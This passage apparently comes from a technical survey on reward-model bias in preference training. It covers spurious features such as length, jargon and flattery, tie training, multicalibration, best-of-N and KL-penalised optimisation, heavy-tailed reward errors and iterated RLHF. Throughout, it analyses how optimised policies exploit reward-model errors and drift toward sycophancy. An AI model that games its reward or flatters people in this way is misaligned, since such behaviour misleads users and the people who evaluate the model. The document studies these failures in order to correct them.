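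These correlations alone don't show that labellers like the features for their own sake. In the controlled pairs, people's preference for structure was substantially stronger than in the training data, which suggests that they do like structure itself, but their preference for jargon was weaker. A plausible explanation is that answers with jargon in the training data were often better in other ways, and the reward models learned to reward the jargon too. Further training on rewritten pairs fits this explanation, since it brought the reward models closer to people on jargon and vagueness but slightly further away on structure and sycophancy.

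The reward models seem to have added most of the bias towards vagueness and jargon, so a correction based on suitable human labels could reduce it. The preference for lists, however, comes largely from people, and developers have to decide whether it is a bias at all.

### How faultless labels can still produce a bias

The jargon result suggests that a reward model can acquire a bias even if the labellers have none. Moya and colleagues argue that this is the normal outcome of preference training, even with unlimited data. They study direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Their analysis also covers ordinary reward models, because both methods use the same loss in the simple case they study.

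In that case, the score is a weighted sum of features. Take one measure of quality with weight $\theta_c$ and one spurious feature with weight $\theta_s$. For each comparison, let $\Delta_c$ and $\Delta_s$ be the winner's value minus the loser's. Write $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ for the averages of these gaps, and $\Sigma_{cc}$, $\Sigma_{ss}$ and $\Sigma_{cs}$ for the averages of $\Delta_c^2$, $\Delta_s^2$ and $\Delta_c\Delta_s$. If score gaps are small, the logistic function is nearly a straight line, and the loss is lowest when

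$$\Sigma_{cc}\theta_c+\Sigma_{cs}\theta_s=2\mu_c,\qquad \Sigma_{cs}\theta_c+\Sigma_{ss}\theta_s=2\mu_s .$$

Solving for the spurious weight gives

$$\theta_s=\frac{2\,(\Sigma_{cc}\,\mu_s-\Sigma_{cs}\,\mu_c)}{\Sigma_{cc}\Sigma_{ss}-\Sigma_{cs}^2}.$$

The feature can gain weight because winners have more of it on average ($\mu_s\neq 0$) or because its gap is correlated with the quality gap ($\Sigma_{cs}\neq 0$). If either condition holds, the weight is zero only when the two terms in the numerator cancel. Sample size doesn't appear in the formula, so collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't change the weight.

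For example, suppose the better answer always wins, so length never decides a label. In half of the comparisons the winner is better by 1 point and longer by 1 unit, and in the other half it is better by 2 points and no longer. The formula still gives $\theta_c=\theta_s=1$, so a unit of length raises the score as much as a point of quality. Length gets this weight because it makes the 1-point wins easier to predict. The score gaps here are too large for the straight-line approximation, but under gradient descent on the exact loss, both weights keep growing and their ratio approaches one.

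A multicalibration auditor would find almost nothing wrong with this model. In the training data the longer answer always wins, and the model correctly predicts this. The error appears only when the longer answer is worse, and the data contain no such comparison. The bias arises because the comparisons don't show how much of a win is due to quality and how much to length, and it doesn't appear in the labels or the average errors.

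The theorem is weaker than its usual summary, that preference training rewards every feature correlated with true value. The formula can give length a negative weight, for instance if winners and losers are equally long on average but length and quality gaps rise together. The theorem also holds only "generically", meaning that the formula's two terms can cancel exactly in rare cases. In one important case, the feature gaps between the two answers follow a normal distribution centred on zero and the labels depend only on quality, so the terms cancel and the spurious weight is zero. More generally, suppose labellers follow the Bradley–Terry formula with true quality as the score, and the reward model can represent true quality. With unlimited data, the exact loss is then lowest at the true reward, which gives length no weight.

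One of the simulations by Moya and colleagues comes close to this case. Its labels depended only on the quality features, which were correlated with the spurious ones. The spurious weights rose above their predicted level and then drifted down, but they were still above it after 15,000 steps. They probably overshot because the first training step changes each weight in proportion to the average gap between winners and losers, which raises the weight of any feature that winners have more of. Longer training can reverse some of this increase.

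The result is therefore most relevant when a reward model can't represent quality well or stops training early. Both are plausible for real reward models, since nobody can supply quality as a ready-made input. In one experiment, a small neural network that received only a scrambled mixture of the features kept relying on the spurious ones. When Moya and colleagues reversed the correlation in the test data, its accuracy stayed near 25% however much training data they added.

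### Training on ties

The remedy that Moya and colleagues propose is to add the missing comparisons. They add pairs of answers with equal true value but different spurious features, and choose the winner of each pair at random. Developers can also include each pair twice, once with each answer as the winner. If $m$ is the score gap between the two answers, the loss on such a pair is

$$-\log\sigma(m)-\log\sigma(-m),$$

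which is lowest at $m=0$. The two answers are equally good, so the model can close the gap only by reducing its weight on the features that differ. The loss function and the rest of the training stay the same.

In the example with length, adding a fixed share of ties between long and short answers changes where training ends up. The quality weight still grows, but the length weight now shrinks towards zero. For small score gaps, Moya and colleagues derive a limit on the remaining spurious weight as a fraction of its original size:

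$$\frac{\alpha\lambda_0}{\alpha\lambda_0+(1-\alpha)\sigma^2}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of ordinary comparisons, $\lambda_0$ measures how much the spurious features vary in those comparisons, and $\sigma^2$ measures how much they vary in ties. If a quarter of the data are ties and the features vary five times as much in them, at most 37.5% of the weight remains. The proof also requires that adding ties doesn't strengthen the signals that push the model towards the spurious features.

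In the neural-network experiment, accuracy under the reversed correlation rose from about 25% to about 70% when ties made up a quarter of the data. Moya and colleagues also trained a language model to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better. Building age, renovation year, chain tier, lobby size and number of employees had no effect on quality but correlated with it in training.

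| Correlation in the test data | Ordinary training | With ties |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 92.3% | 92.4% |
| None | 74.0% | 82.9% |
| Reversed | 64.2% | 86.7% |

The ties recovered most of the accuracy lost when the correlation was reversed, without reducing ordinary accuracy, even though the tied hotels were only nearly equal in quality. The model did better with the correlation reversed than with no correlation. A model that still favoured the spurious features should have done worse with the correlation reversed, so the ties may have pushed some of the weights on those features slightly below zero.

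Some ties are more useful than others. If the model already scores both answers equally, training on the pair changes nothing. A follow-up paper, *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026), derives two ways to choose the most useful ties. One estimates how much each tie would reduce the model's reliance on spurious features, which requires gradients and an estimate of the loss's curvature. The other needs less computation and picks the ties with the largest score gaps, since training on these changes the weights most.

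They tested both rules on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model. In a new version of the hotel task, 500 ties chosen by score gap gave 92.1% accuracy under a reversed correlation, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties. In another task, the safer of two answers was always the right choice and usually contained more emojis. Accuracy there was 68.4% with the selected ties and 59.3% with the random ones. In both tasks, 500 selected ties did better than 750 random ones.

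The researchers built the ties in these experiments by swapping hotel details or deleting emojis, so they knew that quality had hardly changed. With natural answers, a large score gap could also reflect a real difference in quality that the judges missed. Choosing the ties with the largest gaps would then favour faulty ones, and training on them would teach the model to ignore some real differences in quality. *Selective Tie Learning* leaves open how to build reliable ties.

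Ties also can't correct a bias that the judges share. Suppose they overrate flattering answers by 0.3 points. When they call a flattering answer and a plain one equal, the plain one is actually 0.3 points better. Training the model to score both equally teaches it the same 0.3-point bias. In the comments on the post *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a reader raised the similar problem that developers may have access only to what looks good after careful inspection, not to what is good. The person who replied agreed that tie training can't go beyond the careful judgement, but noted that it can still reduce reliance on what looks good at a glance.

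### Calibration across environments

Multicalibration can do more than match average labels if the data come from several environments, meaning sources whose spurious correlations differ. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that predicts a 90% chance of illness. If 85% of patients with that prediction are ill in one hospital and 95% in another, the model may be relying on something specific to each hospital, such as marks that technicians put on X-rays.

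They call a classifier $f$ invariant if a given prediction means the same thing in every environment:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid f(X)=v,\,E=e_i]=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid f(X)=v,\,E=e_j],$$

where $X$ is the input, $Y$ the label and $E$ the environment. This differs from the invariance discussed so far, in which changing only the spurious feature leaves the score unchanged. Wald and colleagues prove that a classifier calibrated in every environment is invariant in their sense, and that one can make any invariant classifier calibrated everywhere by relabelling its predictions. For linear models with normally distributed features, they prove something stronger. If the environments are numerous and varied enough, calibration in all of them forces the weights on the spurious features to zero.

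Suppose flattering answers are usually better in one set of prompts, where they win 80% of comparisons, but win only 60% in another set of equal size. A model that predicts a 70% win rate for them in both sets is right on average but wrong in each set. If quality affects the labels in the same way in both sets, a model that scores only quality can be calibrated in both.

The theory assumes no hidden variables and no direct effect of the environment on the label. It also treats spurious features as effects of the label, as when a patient's illness leads a technician to mark the scan. In preference data, the answers exist before anyone labels them, so the label can't have caused their length. The theory fits only if the label stands for quality itself, which assumes that the labellers aren't biased. Developers would also need to know which environment each comparison came from, and to have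 enough comparisons from each environment to check every level of prediction.

Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, connect this result to multicalibration on pooled data. Ordinary groups depend only on the input. With such groups, predicting the true label rate for every input always satisfies multicalibration, even if that rate reflects a spurious correlation. Wu and colleagues let a group depend on the label as well. A group becomes a function $h(x,y)$ that gives each example a weight, and the condition is

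$$\mathbb{E}\big[h(X,Y)\,(Y-v)\mid f(X)=v\big]=0$$

for every function in the class and every predicted value $v$.

The two sets of prompts show why this helps. In 100 pooled comparisons, the flattering answer wins 70 (40 from the first set and 30 from the second) and loses 30 (10 from the first and 20 from the second). Weighting each win by 8/7 and each loss by 2/3, the ratios of their frequencies in the first set to those in the pool, gives 80 wins and 20 losses, which is the first set's win rate. The weights depend only on the feature and the label, yet they reveal an error that doesn't show up in the pooled average of 70%.

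Wu and colleagues prove that if the class contains such weights for every environment, this extended multicalibration is equivalent to invariance across the environments. A predictor with a small calibration error is also nearly invariant, and vice versa. The class can't contain every possible group, though. The group of all comparisons that the first answer won has a label rate of 100% by construction, so no uncertain prediction could be accurate on it.

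Every step of the original correction loop lowers the squared error, but the extension doesn't guarantee this. The algorithm of Wu and colleagues can return a predictor with a higher average error than the one it started with, because a feature that predicts well in the pool may not be stable across environments. They prove convergence only for a special case with normally distributed data, and they test the algorithm only on predicting numbers. When they predicted income for occupations not seen in training, its error was 0.428, compared with 0.487 for ordinary training and 0.332 for training on the target occupations.

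For preference learning, the algorithm would need environment labels to train a classifier that estimates which environment each comparison came from. Wu and colleagues also offer a version that doesn't need these labels. It gives more weight to examples that an earlier model predicted badly, on the assumption that these belong to neglected groups. In preference data, many of these examples could instead be comparisons that labellers disagreed on or got wrong.

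Even with good environment labels, neither method removes a bias that all the labellers share. If flattery raises the win rate equally in every environment, it counts as a stable feature, and the model keeps it. Adding experts who ignore flattery would make its effect vary, but their labels would probably differ from ordinary labellers' in other ways too. If experts choose the factually correct answer 90% of the time and ordinary labellers choose it 60% of the time, correctness isn't stable either, and a model that has to be invariant across the two groups can't fully use it.

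## Whether a correction survives optimisation

A reward model that fits sound labels in every group developers check is accurate on average over one set of answers, but optimisation replaces that set with another. Some guarantees carry over to the new answers, and their strength depends on how far optimisation shifts the distribution and where the remaining errors lie.

### When accuracy carries over

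Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, studied the same problem in population surveys, where researchers know an outcome for one set of people and want its average in another set with a different make-up. Write $p_s(z)$ for how common an example $z$ is in the source data, $p_t(z)$ for how common it is in the target, and $w(z)=p_t(z)/p_s(z)$ for their ratio. The average error of a predictor $f$ in the target is then

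$$\mathbb{E}_t[c(z)-f(z)]=\mathbb{E}_s\big[w(z)\,(c(z)-f(z))\big].$$

The right-hand side is an average over the source data alone and has the same form as the multiaccuracy condition, with $w$ as the group function. If the class of groups contains $w$, the average error in the target is at most the tolerance $\alpha$. If the class contains only a function close to $w$, the bound grows with the distance between that function and $w$. A single corrected predictor therefore works for every target whose ratio lies in or near the class, even if the target is not known in advance.

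In one test, Kim, Kern and colleagues used a US health survey to predict 15-year death rates in another survey, where the actual rate was 10.1 percentage points lower. A random forest's prediction was off by 1.1 points, and multicalibration reduced the error to 0.5. For people aged 18 to 24, the error fell from 6.0 points to 1.8, but for those over 75 it rose from 0.5 to 2.2. In another test, on voting, the researchers exaggerated the difference between the populations. An auditor based on decision trees kept the error low when the shift followed a decision tree, but left considerable errors when it followed a logistic formula.

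The theorem assumes that a given example has the same distribution of outcomes in both populations. This is easier to accept for reward models than for hospitals, because an answer's quality doesn't depend on which policy wrote it. The assumption holds for whole answers but can fail when they are summarised by a feature such as length, because the average quality of long answers drops once a policy learns to pad.

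Wu and colleagues explain that keeping the error small within each group also requires the class to contain every group function multiplied by the ratio. To protect long answers, an auditor would have to check them using the weights that optimisation will give them.

### The ratio for best-of-N

For best-of-N, the ratio has a simple form. The bound derived here combines it with the results above and does not come from any of the cited papers. Let the score $r$ and the true reward $R$ both lie between 0 and 1. For example, the score could be the predicted chance that an answer beats a fixed reference answer. Let $F_x(r)$ be the fraction of the reference policy's answers to prompt $x$ that score below $r$, and ignore ties. An answer wins if the other $N-1$ candidates all score lower, which happens with probability $F_x(r)^{N-1}$. Any of the $N$ candidates could be the winner, so

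$$\frac{\pi_N(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=N\,F_x\big(r(x,y)\big)^{N-1}\le N .$$

The ratio depends only on the prompt and the score. Suppose that the reward model is calibrated for each prompt with average error $\varepsilon$, meaning that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\Big[\big|\,\mathbb{E}[R\mid x,r]-r\,\big|\;\Big|\;x\Big]\le\varepsilon .$$

Best-of-$N$ multiplies the weight of each of these errors by at most $N$, so the selected answer's expected true reward differs from its expected score by at most $N\varepsilon$.

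With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $N=64$, the bound is 0.64, which is too large to be useful on a scale from 0 to 1. The true worst case is only a little better. If the top-scoring 1% of answers score near 1 but are worthless, and all other scores are exact, best-of-64 picks a worthless answer 47% of the time. If instead every score is 0.01 too high, the selected answer's score is also only 0.01 too high, however large $N$ is. The harm from a given average error therefore depends on whether the error is concentrated among the highest scores.

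A stricter measure of error tightens the bound. If the root-mean-square calibration error is 0.01, large errors can affect only a tiny fraction of answers, and the bound is $0.01\times N/\sqrt{2N-1}$, or 0.057 at $N=64$.

Developers could also audit the average error over selected answers directly. Ye and Li prove that if the class contains a function $h$, a shift proportional to $h$ multiplies the tolerance by at most $1/\mathbb{E}[h]$. Taking $h=F_x^{N-1}$, which averages $1/N$, gives the factor $N$ again. If the auditor instead checks the full weight $NF_x^{N-1}$ to a tolerance of $\alpha$, the average error over selected answers is at most $\alpha$. However, weighting makes the estimate noisier. At $N=64$, the weighted sample is only about as informative as an unweighted one 1/32 of its size. Each correction also changes the scores, and therefore the weights, so the auditor has to recompute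 the weights every round.

None of this conflicts with the theorem that audit scores cannot identify substitution, because the audit answers here come from the reference policy itself.

### Calibration for each prompt

Calibration for each prompt is a much stronger condition than calibration on average. Suppose half the prompts are easy and half are hard. Every answer to an easy prompt has a true reward of 0.9, and every answer to a hard prompt has a true reward of 0.5. The reward model scores answers to easy prompts 0.7 or 0.9 at random, and answers to hard prompts 0.5 or 0.7. Half the answers that score 0.7 have a true reward of 0.9 and half have 0.5, so their average is 0.7. Answers that score 0.5 or 0.9 have a true reward equal to their score, so the model is perfectly calibrated on average.

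With a large $N$, best-of-N picks answers scoring 0.9 on easy prompts and 0.7 on hard ones. The average score rises from 0.7 to 0.8, but the average true reward stays at 0.7. The scores distinguish easy prompts from hard ones but contain no information about which answer to a prompt is better.

Ordinary preference data can't establish whether a reward model is calibrated on each prompt, because they don't determine the overall level of a prompt's scores. Developers would need ratings, or comparisons with a fixed reference answer, for many answers to the same prompt.

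Even exact calibration for each prompt doesn't stop features from drifting. If better answers tend to be longer, selection makes answers longer. Calibration can also hide a bias at a given score. Suppose answers scoring 0.8 have an average true reward of 0.8, but the flattering ones have a true reward of 0.6 and the plain ones 1.0. Best-of-N does no damage here, because among answers with the same score, it picks flattering and plain ones in the same proportions as the reference policy. A policy trained by reinforcement learning might end up producing mostly flattering ones, since they get the same score. Checking calibration within groups such as "flattering answers" would expose this error.

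### The ratio for a trained policy

The best policy under a Kullback–Leibler penalty has the ratio $e^{r/\beta}/Z(x)$, which also depends only on the prompt and the score. With scores between 0 and 1, $Z(x)$ is at least 1, so the ratio is at most $e^{1/\beta}$ and the gap between score and true reward is at most $\varepsilon e^{1/\beta}$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, this bound is 0.074 at $\beta=0.5$ but about 220 at $\beta=0.1$, which is too large to be useful.

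That bound is often far too pessimistic, because the ratio at any score can't exceed one divided by the share of reference answers that score at least as high. It becomes huge only if the highest scores are very rare. If the reference policy's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the largest ratio is

$$\frac{1/\beta}{1-e^{-1/\beta}},$$

or about 10 at $\beta=0.1$, and the bound is 0.10.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) found that a variant of best-of-N comes very close to this optimal policy. The variant sets the number of candidates to one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution. When scores are evenly spread and both policies have the same average score, the variant's divergence from the reference policy exceeds the optimum by at most 0.007. The most it can multiply a response's probability, relative to the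 reference policy, is the average number of candidates. In theory, penalised training and best-of-N therefore produce similar policies, and both are most sensitive to errors among the highest scores.

Real training can favour some answers over others with the same score, as in the flattery example, and it can raise the probability of a rare answer by more than the formula allows. The bound doesn't cover either case.

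### Low error without low regret

Regret is the true reward of a good comparison policy minus that of the policy developers end up with. A low average error doesn't ensure low regret. In the example where the top-scoring 1% of answers are worthless, best-of-8 picks one of them 8% of the time, but best-of-1,000 almost always does.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, conclude that if the reward model and the true reward rarely disagree about which of two reference answers is better, best-of-N with the right $N$ is optimal for win rate, which is how often the selected answer beats another answer. If $N$ is too large, best-of-N again exploits the reward model's errors. They propose a variant that also penalises answers the reference policy is unlikely to give, and prove that its performance doesn't decay as $N$ grows.

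They also prove that a small error of this kind doesn't guarantee low regret in average true reward. For example, suppose that 1% of answers are excellent and worth 1, while the rest are worth at most 0.1. The reward model ranks the rest correctly but puts the excellent answers last. Its ranking differs from the true one on only 2% of pairs. Its top-ranked answer beats 99% of reference answers, compared with 99.5% for an excellent one, but is worth at most 0.1 instead of 1.

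Sriraman and Block contrast their result with a 2025 analysis by Audrey Huang and others, who assumed a small mean squared error and studied average true reward. In that setting, a more complicated method did better than best-of-N in theory, but Sriraman and Block say that well-tuned best-of-N mostly did better in practice. Under both analyses, developers still have to find the right $N$, which requires some measure of true quality.

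### What an extreme score reveals

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the score as true reward plus an error and study errors that are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. They prove that if the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score and almost no divergence from the reference policy.

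Suppose the chance of a score above $t$ is $t^{-3}$, so that one answer in a billion scores above 1,000. A policy that gives such answers one time in a thousand, and otherwise matches the reference policy, raises the average score by at least one point. Its divergence from the reference policy is only about 0.013. A policy that gives answers scoring above a million, one time in a million, achieves the same gain with a divergence of about 0.00003. If scores instead followed a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, giving answers that score above 1,000 one time in a thousand would require a divergence of about 500.

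If the extreme scores come from errors, a policy that earns them is no better than the reference policy, and the KL penalty hardly discourages it. Kwa and colleagues note that training might not find these policies, and that a bounded reward prevents the problem. However, a bound that preserves the order of the scores makes no difference to best-of-N.

With light tails and errors that are independent of true reward, the result reverses. If true reward has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes its average grow without limit. This requires independence, as an example from Kwa and colleagues shows. True reward follows a standard normal distribution, and the score has a normal error with standard deviation 2 when true reward lies between −1 and 1, and no error otherwise. Errors average zero at every level of quality, yet almost all the extreme scores come from mediocre answers. Kwa and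 colleagues put the average true reward of the highest-scoring answers at 0 in the limit. A direct calculation gives 1, but the average stops growing in either case.

Calibration requires a reward model's error to average zero at each score, which is different from averaging zero at each level of quality. A calibrated model would have lowered those extreme scores.

In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) work out the limits for best-of-N when true reward is bounded. The table applies their formulas to a case where half the answers are correct and have a true reward of 1, and the other half have a true reward of 0.

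| Error added to the true reward | Share of selected answers that are correct as $N$ grows without limit |
|---|---|
| Normal, same spread for every answer | 100% |
| Laplace (exponential tails), scale 1 | 73% |
| Student's t (heavy tails) | 50% |
| Normal, wider spread for wrong answers | 0% |

With normal errors, a correct answer is much more likely than a wrong one to get an extreme score, because it needs an error one point smaller. With heavy-tailed errors, that point hardly matters, so an extreme score is almost no evidence that the answer is correct. In the last row, only wrong answers have errors large enough to produce the most extreme scores. This can happen even when a model ranks pairs well. In simulations where errors were larger for worse answers, Gui and colleagues found a case in which best-of-N eventually lowered true reward although the model ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly.

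The hopeful results assume that, for each prompt, a higher score indicates a better answer even among the highest-scoring answers. This holds if the reward model is calibrated for each prompt, or if its errors are independent and normally distributed. The pessimistic results drop this assumption and allow large errors to be concentrated among rare, high-scoring answers, which can happen even when the average error is low.

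Gui and colleagues make this precise for best-of-N. Rank each prompt's answers by score, and let $Q(u)$ be the average true reward at quantile $u$. The true reward of best-of-N is

$$V_N=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du .$$

If $Q$ never falls as $u$ rises, $V_N$ never falls as $N$ rises. The scores don't need to be calibrated, as long as their order is right on average. At $N=64$, the winner is above roughly the 99th percentile half the time, so $V_{64}$ depends mostly on $Q$ in the top few percent.

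Gui and colleagues prove that $V_N$ has at most as many turning points as $Q$. If $Q$ rises, falls and rises again at widely separated quantiles, $V_N$ can do the same. A single peak is therefore guaranteed only when $Q$ has one, and developers who stop at the first decline may sometimes stop too early. Khalaf and colleagues are too general when they state that, for any bounded true reward, true reward either moves in one direction or turns exactly once as optimisation increases.

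### Tests on real reward models

The limited evidence from real models is more reassuring than the worst cases. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, gave to 16,000 outputs from a small Llama chat model, and the distribution looked roughly normal. They then searched for text with extreme scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring text they found in 1% of its outputs would raise its average score by only about 0.02 points, at a divergence of 13. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed too. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the overoptimisation seen in other experiments comes from errors that depend on true quality.

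Gui and colleagues directly measured the correctness of the highest-scoring answers, using public data with 32 answers per prompt and known correctness. The data covered 13 reward models on five tasks: mathematics, science questions, general knowledge, instruction following and programming. For each of the 65 combinations of model and task, they calculated the tail excess, the average correctness of the top-scoring eighth of answers minus the average for all answers.

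The tail excess was negative in only six combinations, all in programming. The reward model Eurus-RM-7B did best at $N=2$ and lost 5.9 percentage points by $N=32$. Three others did worse than random choice as soon as they had more than one answer to choose from. By $N=32$, the losses were 16.5 points for Starling-7B, 17.1 for InternLM2-7B and 7.6 for the much larger Nemotron-340B. Gui and colleagues did not establish which features of the programs caused these losses.

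They then used half the data to choose a limit on $N$ and the other half to test it. In the six bad combinations, the limit gained 9.2 points over best-of-32. Choosing more randomly among the high-scoring answers gained just as much. The tail excess and ordinary ranking accuracy both predicted very well where a limit would help, and the difference between them was within the noise. A standard audit may therefore catch many of these failures, although in theory it could miss them.

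How developers present the answers can also matter. On a set of mathematics problems with 256 answers each, correctness showed no clear decline when the Tulu-3 8B reward model was given both question and answer. When it was given only the answer, in a different chat format, correctness peaked at $N=4$ and fell by 6.0 points by $N=256$. Hiding the question but keeping the original format caused no clear decline, so the change of format may have caused the drop.

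These results cover only answers that a program or answer key can check. To test for flattery or false confidence in open-ended advice, developers would need trustworthy judgements of the highest-scoring answers. No test can show that a correction holds at an $N$ larger than the number of answers the test includes, because a flaw in the top fraction $\delta$ of scores is almost undetectable until $N$ approaches $1/\delta$.

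### New labels after each round

Developers can collect new labels on the optimised policy's answers, retrain the reward model and optimise again, rather than rely on the original correction to carry over. The reward model is then trained on the kinds of answers the policy now gives. But each round of optimisation changes those answers again, so the process could stabilise or keep moving from one exploit to the next.

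*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) ran four such rounds with small models. The policy had 410 million parameters and the main reward models had 70 million. A reward model with 7 billion parameters served as both the labeller and the true reward. Each round collected labels for 1,000 instructions and then trained the policy for 6,000 steps.

The gap between score and true reward narrowed with each round. In the first round, the policy's true reward fell below zero once its divergence passed about 200. By the fourth, true reward stayed positive even at high divergence, as long as each round restarted from the original policy. Improvements levelled off after about three rounds, and slight overoptimisation remained after four.

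Training each reward model on the labels from all rounds worked best. Part of the advantage comes from having more data, but reward models trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first one, so the new answers themselves helped. Keeping old labels may also help by limiting the ratio between distributions. If the data combine answers from $k$ policies in equal parts and the next policy behaves like one of them, no answer is more than $k$ times as common under the new policy as in the data. With four policies and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the gap between score and true reward is then at most 0.04. Without the old labels, the policy could return to an exploit that the latest data no longer cover.

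Restarting from the original policy in each round was the most reliable choice. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered. Its average true reward was no higher than zero in rounds three and four. A better reward model can't easily repair a policy that has lost most of its variety. Blending each optimised policy with its starting point did better on average, but the worst runs still didn't recover.

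This is evidence of improvement over a few rounds, but it doesn't prove convergence. The experiment measured overall reward and divergence, so it can't show whether exploitation moved from one feature to another. The simulated labeller was also right by definition. If human labellers overrated flattery, each round would collect more labels with the same mistake, and the reward model could converge on their bias.

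## How much data is needed as features multiply

The guarantees so far assume that the average error in each group is known. In practice, developers must estimate it from labelled comparisons, and the number of groups grows quickly with the number of features. Twenty yes-or-no features define about 3.5 billion conjunctions ($3^{20}$), such as "long, flattering and without a list", because a conjunction can require, exclude or ignore each feature. A few tens of thousands of comparisons are enough to check all of them at once, but only if error is defined in a way that gives small groups very little weight.

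The largest error allowed is $\varepsilon$, which is 0.05 (5 percentage points) for most of the sample sizes below. Unless stated otherwise, the sample sizes leave out constants and minor logarithmic factors, so they are only rough orders of magnitude.

### Why billions of groups cost so little

Measuring the average error in one group to within $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, or 400. The chance of a misleading estimate falls exponentially as the data grow, so a modest amount of extra data can offset a huge increase in the number of estimates. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, $n$ comparisons measure a fixed reward model's error on every group in a class $G$ to within $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if

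$$n\ \ge\ \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{2|G|}{\delta}.$$

The error here is unconditional, as in the definition of multiaccuracy, so it isn't divided by the size of the group. For all 3.5 billion conjunctions and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives about 20,500 comparisons, including constants. Doubling the number of features from 20 to 40 squares the number of groups but raises the number of comparisons needed only to about 38,000.

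Learning a multiaccurate model takes about as much data as checking one. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, prove a general result that implies a rate of $\log|G|/\varepsilon^2$, or about 8,800 comparisons for the 20 features. Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, prove that no method can do much better in general. Their lower bound replaces $\log|G|$ with the VC dimension of $G$, the largest number of examples that $G$ can divide in every possible way. The VC dimension is 20 for conjunctions of 20 features, close to $\log 3^{20}\approx 22$. The correction loop of Kim and colleagues has a much weaker guarantee of about $\log|G|/\varepsilon^4$, or 3.5 million comparisons, because their analysis uses fresh data in each of up to $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds.

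An alternative is to estimate the label rate separately for each combination of all $k$ features. This takes about $2^k/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, because data from one combination don't help estimate the label rate for another. The table compares the approaches, using Noarov and Roth's rate for multicalibration, $1/\varepsilon^3+\log|G|/\varepsilon^2$.

| Yes-or-no features | Estimate every combination | Multiaccuracy on all conjunctions | Multicalibration on all conjunctions |
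|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12,800 | 2,200 | 10,200 |
| 10 | 410,000 | 4,400 | 12,400 |
| 20 | 420 million | 8,800 | 17,000 |
| 40 | 440 trillion | 17,600 | 26,000 |

Sharing data across groups can also help on a small scale. Kim and colleagues corrected an income predictor with 3,017 audit records and a small decision tree as the auditor. The corrected predictor was more accurate overall than separate neural networks trained on the same records for each of four groups defined by race and sex.

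### Why accuracy at every predicted value costs more

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that about $\varepsilon^{-3}$ samples are necessary and sufficient to bring multicalibration error down to $\varepsilon$, if the number of groups may grow as a power of $1/\varepsilon$. The error is the worst group's total across all predicted values. Plain calibration needs only about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ samples, because a model can satisfy it by predicting the overall average every time. At $\varepsilon=0.05$, these rates give 8,000 samples for multicalibration and 400 for plain calibration.

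The upper bound comes from balancing two errors. If a model rounds its predictions to $K$ values, the rounding adds an error of about $1/K$. Each value then covers about $n/K$ of the $n$ samples, so its estimated label rate is off by about $\sqrt{K/n}$. To keep both errors near $\varepsilon$, $K$ has to be about $1/\varepsilon$ and $n$ about $K/\varepsilon^2=1/\varepsilon^3$.

The lower bound shows that some problems can't be solved with less data. For example, comparisons could be sorted into $m$ equally common bands by how much longer the first answer is. The first answer's win rate rises from each band to the next, but each band also has a small hidden shift, up or down, of a size proportional to $1/m$. To save data, a model might predict the same win rate for several bands. Its prediction would then be too high for the lower bands and too low for the upper ones, and the error would show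 up in a group containing only the lower bands.

A small collection of groups can replace all such dividing lines. In the paper's construction, the number of groups grows only with the fourth power of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. A model with a small error on all these groups must be close to the true win rate in most bands, and when $m$ is near $1/\varepsilon$, it is close enough to reveal the hidden shifts. Detecting a shift of size $1/m$ in a band takes about $m^2$ samples, so $m$ bands take about $m^3$, or about $\varepsilon^{-3}$.

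This argument fails if the number of groups stays fixed while $\varepsilon$ shrinks. The groups divide the data into at most $2^{|G|}$ cells, and estimating each cell's label rate takes $2^{|G|}/\varepsilon^2$ samples. With only a few features, this method needs fewer samples than multicalibration. At $\varepsilon=0.05$, four features take 6,400 samples, compared with 8,000 for multicalibration before including its term for the number of groups.

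Earlier methods had much worse guarantees. On the same measure of error, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' original procedure needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-7}$ samples, or 1.3 billion, and one later boosting method needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-10}$. The upper bound in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* is on the order of $\varepsilon^{-3}\log|G|$, or 176,000 samples for the 20 features. Two months later, Noarov and Roth reduced this to 17,000 by showing that the logarithm needs to multiply only $\varepsilon^{-2}$.

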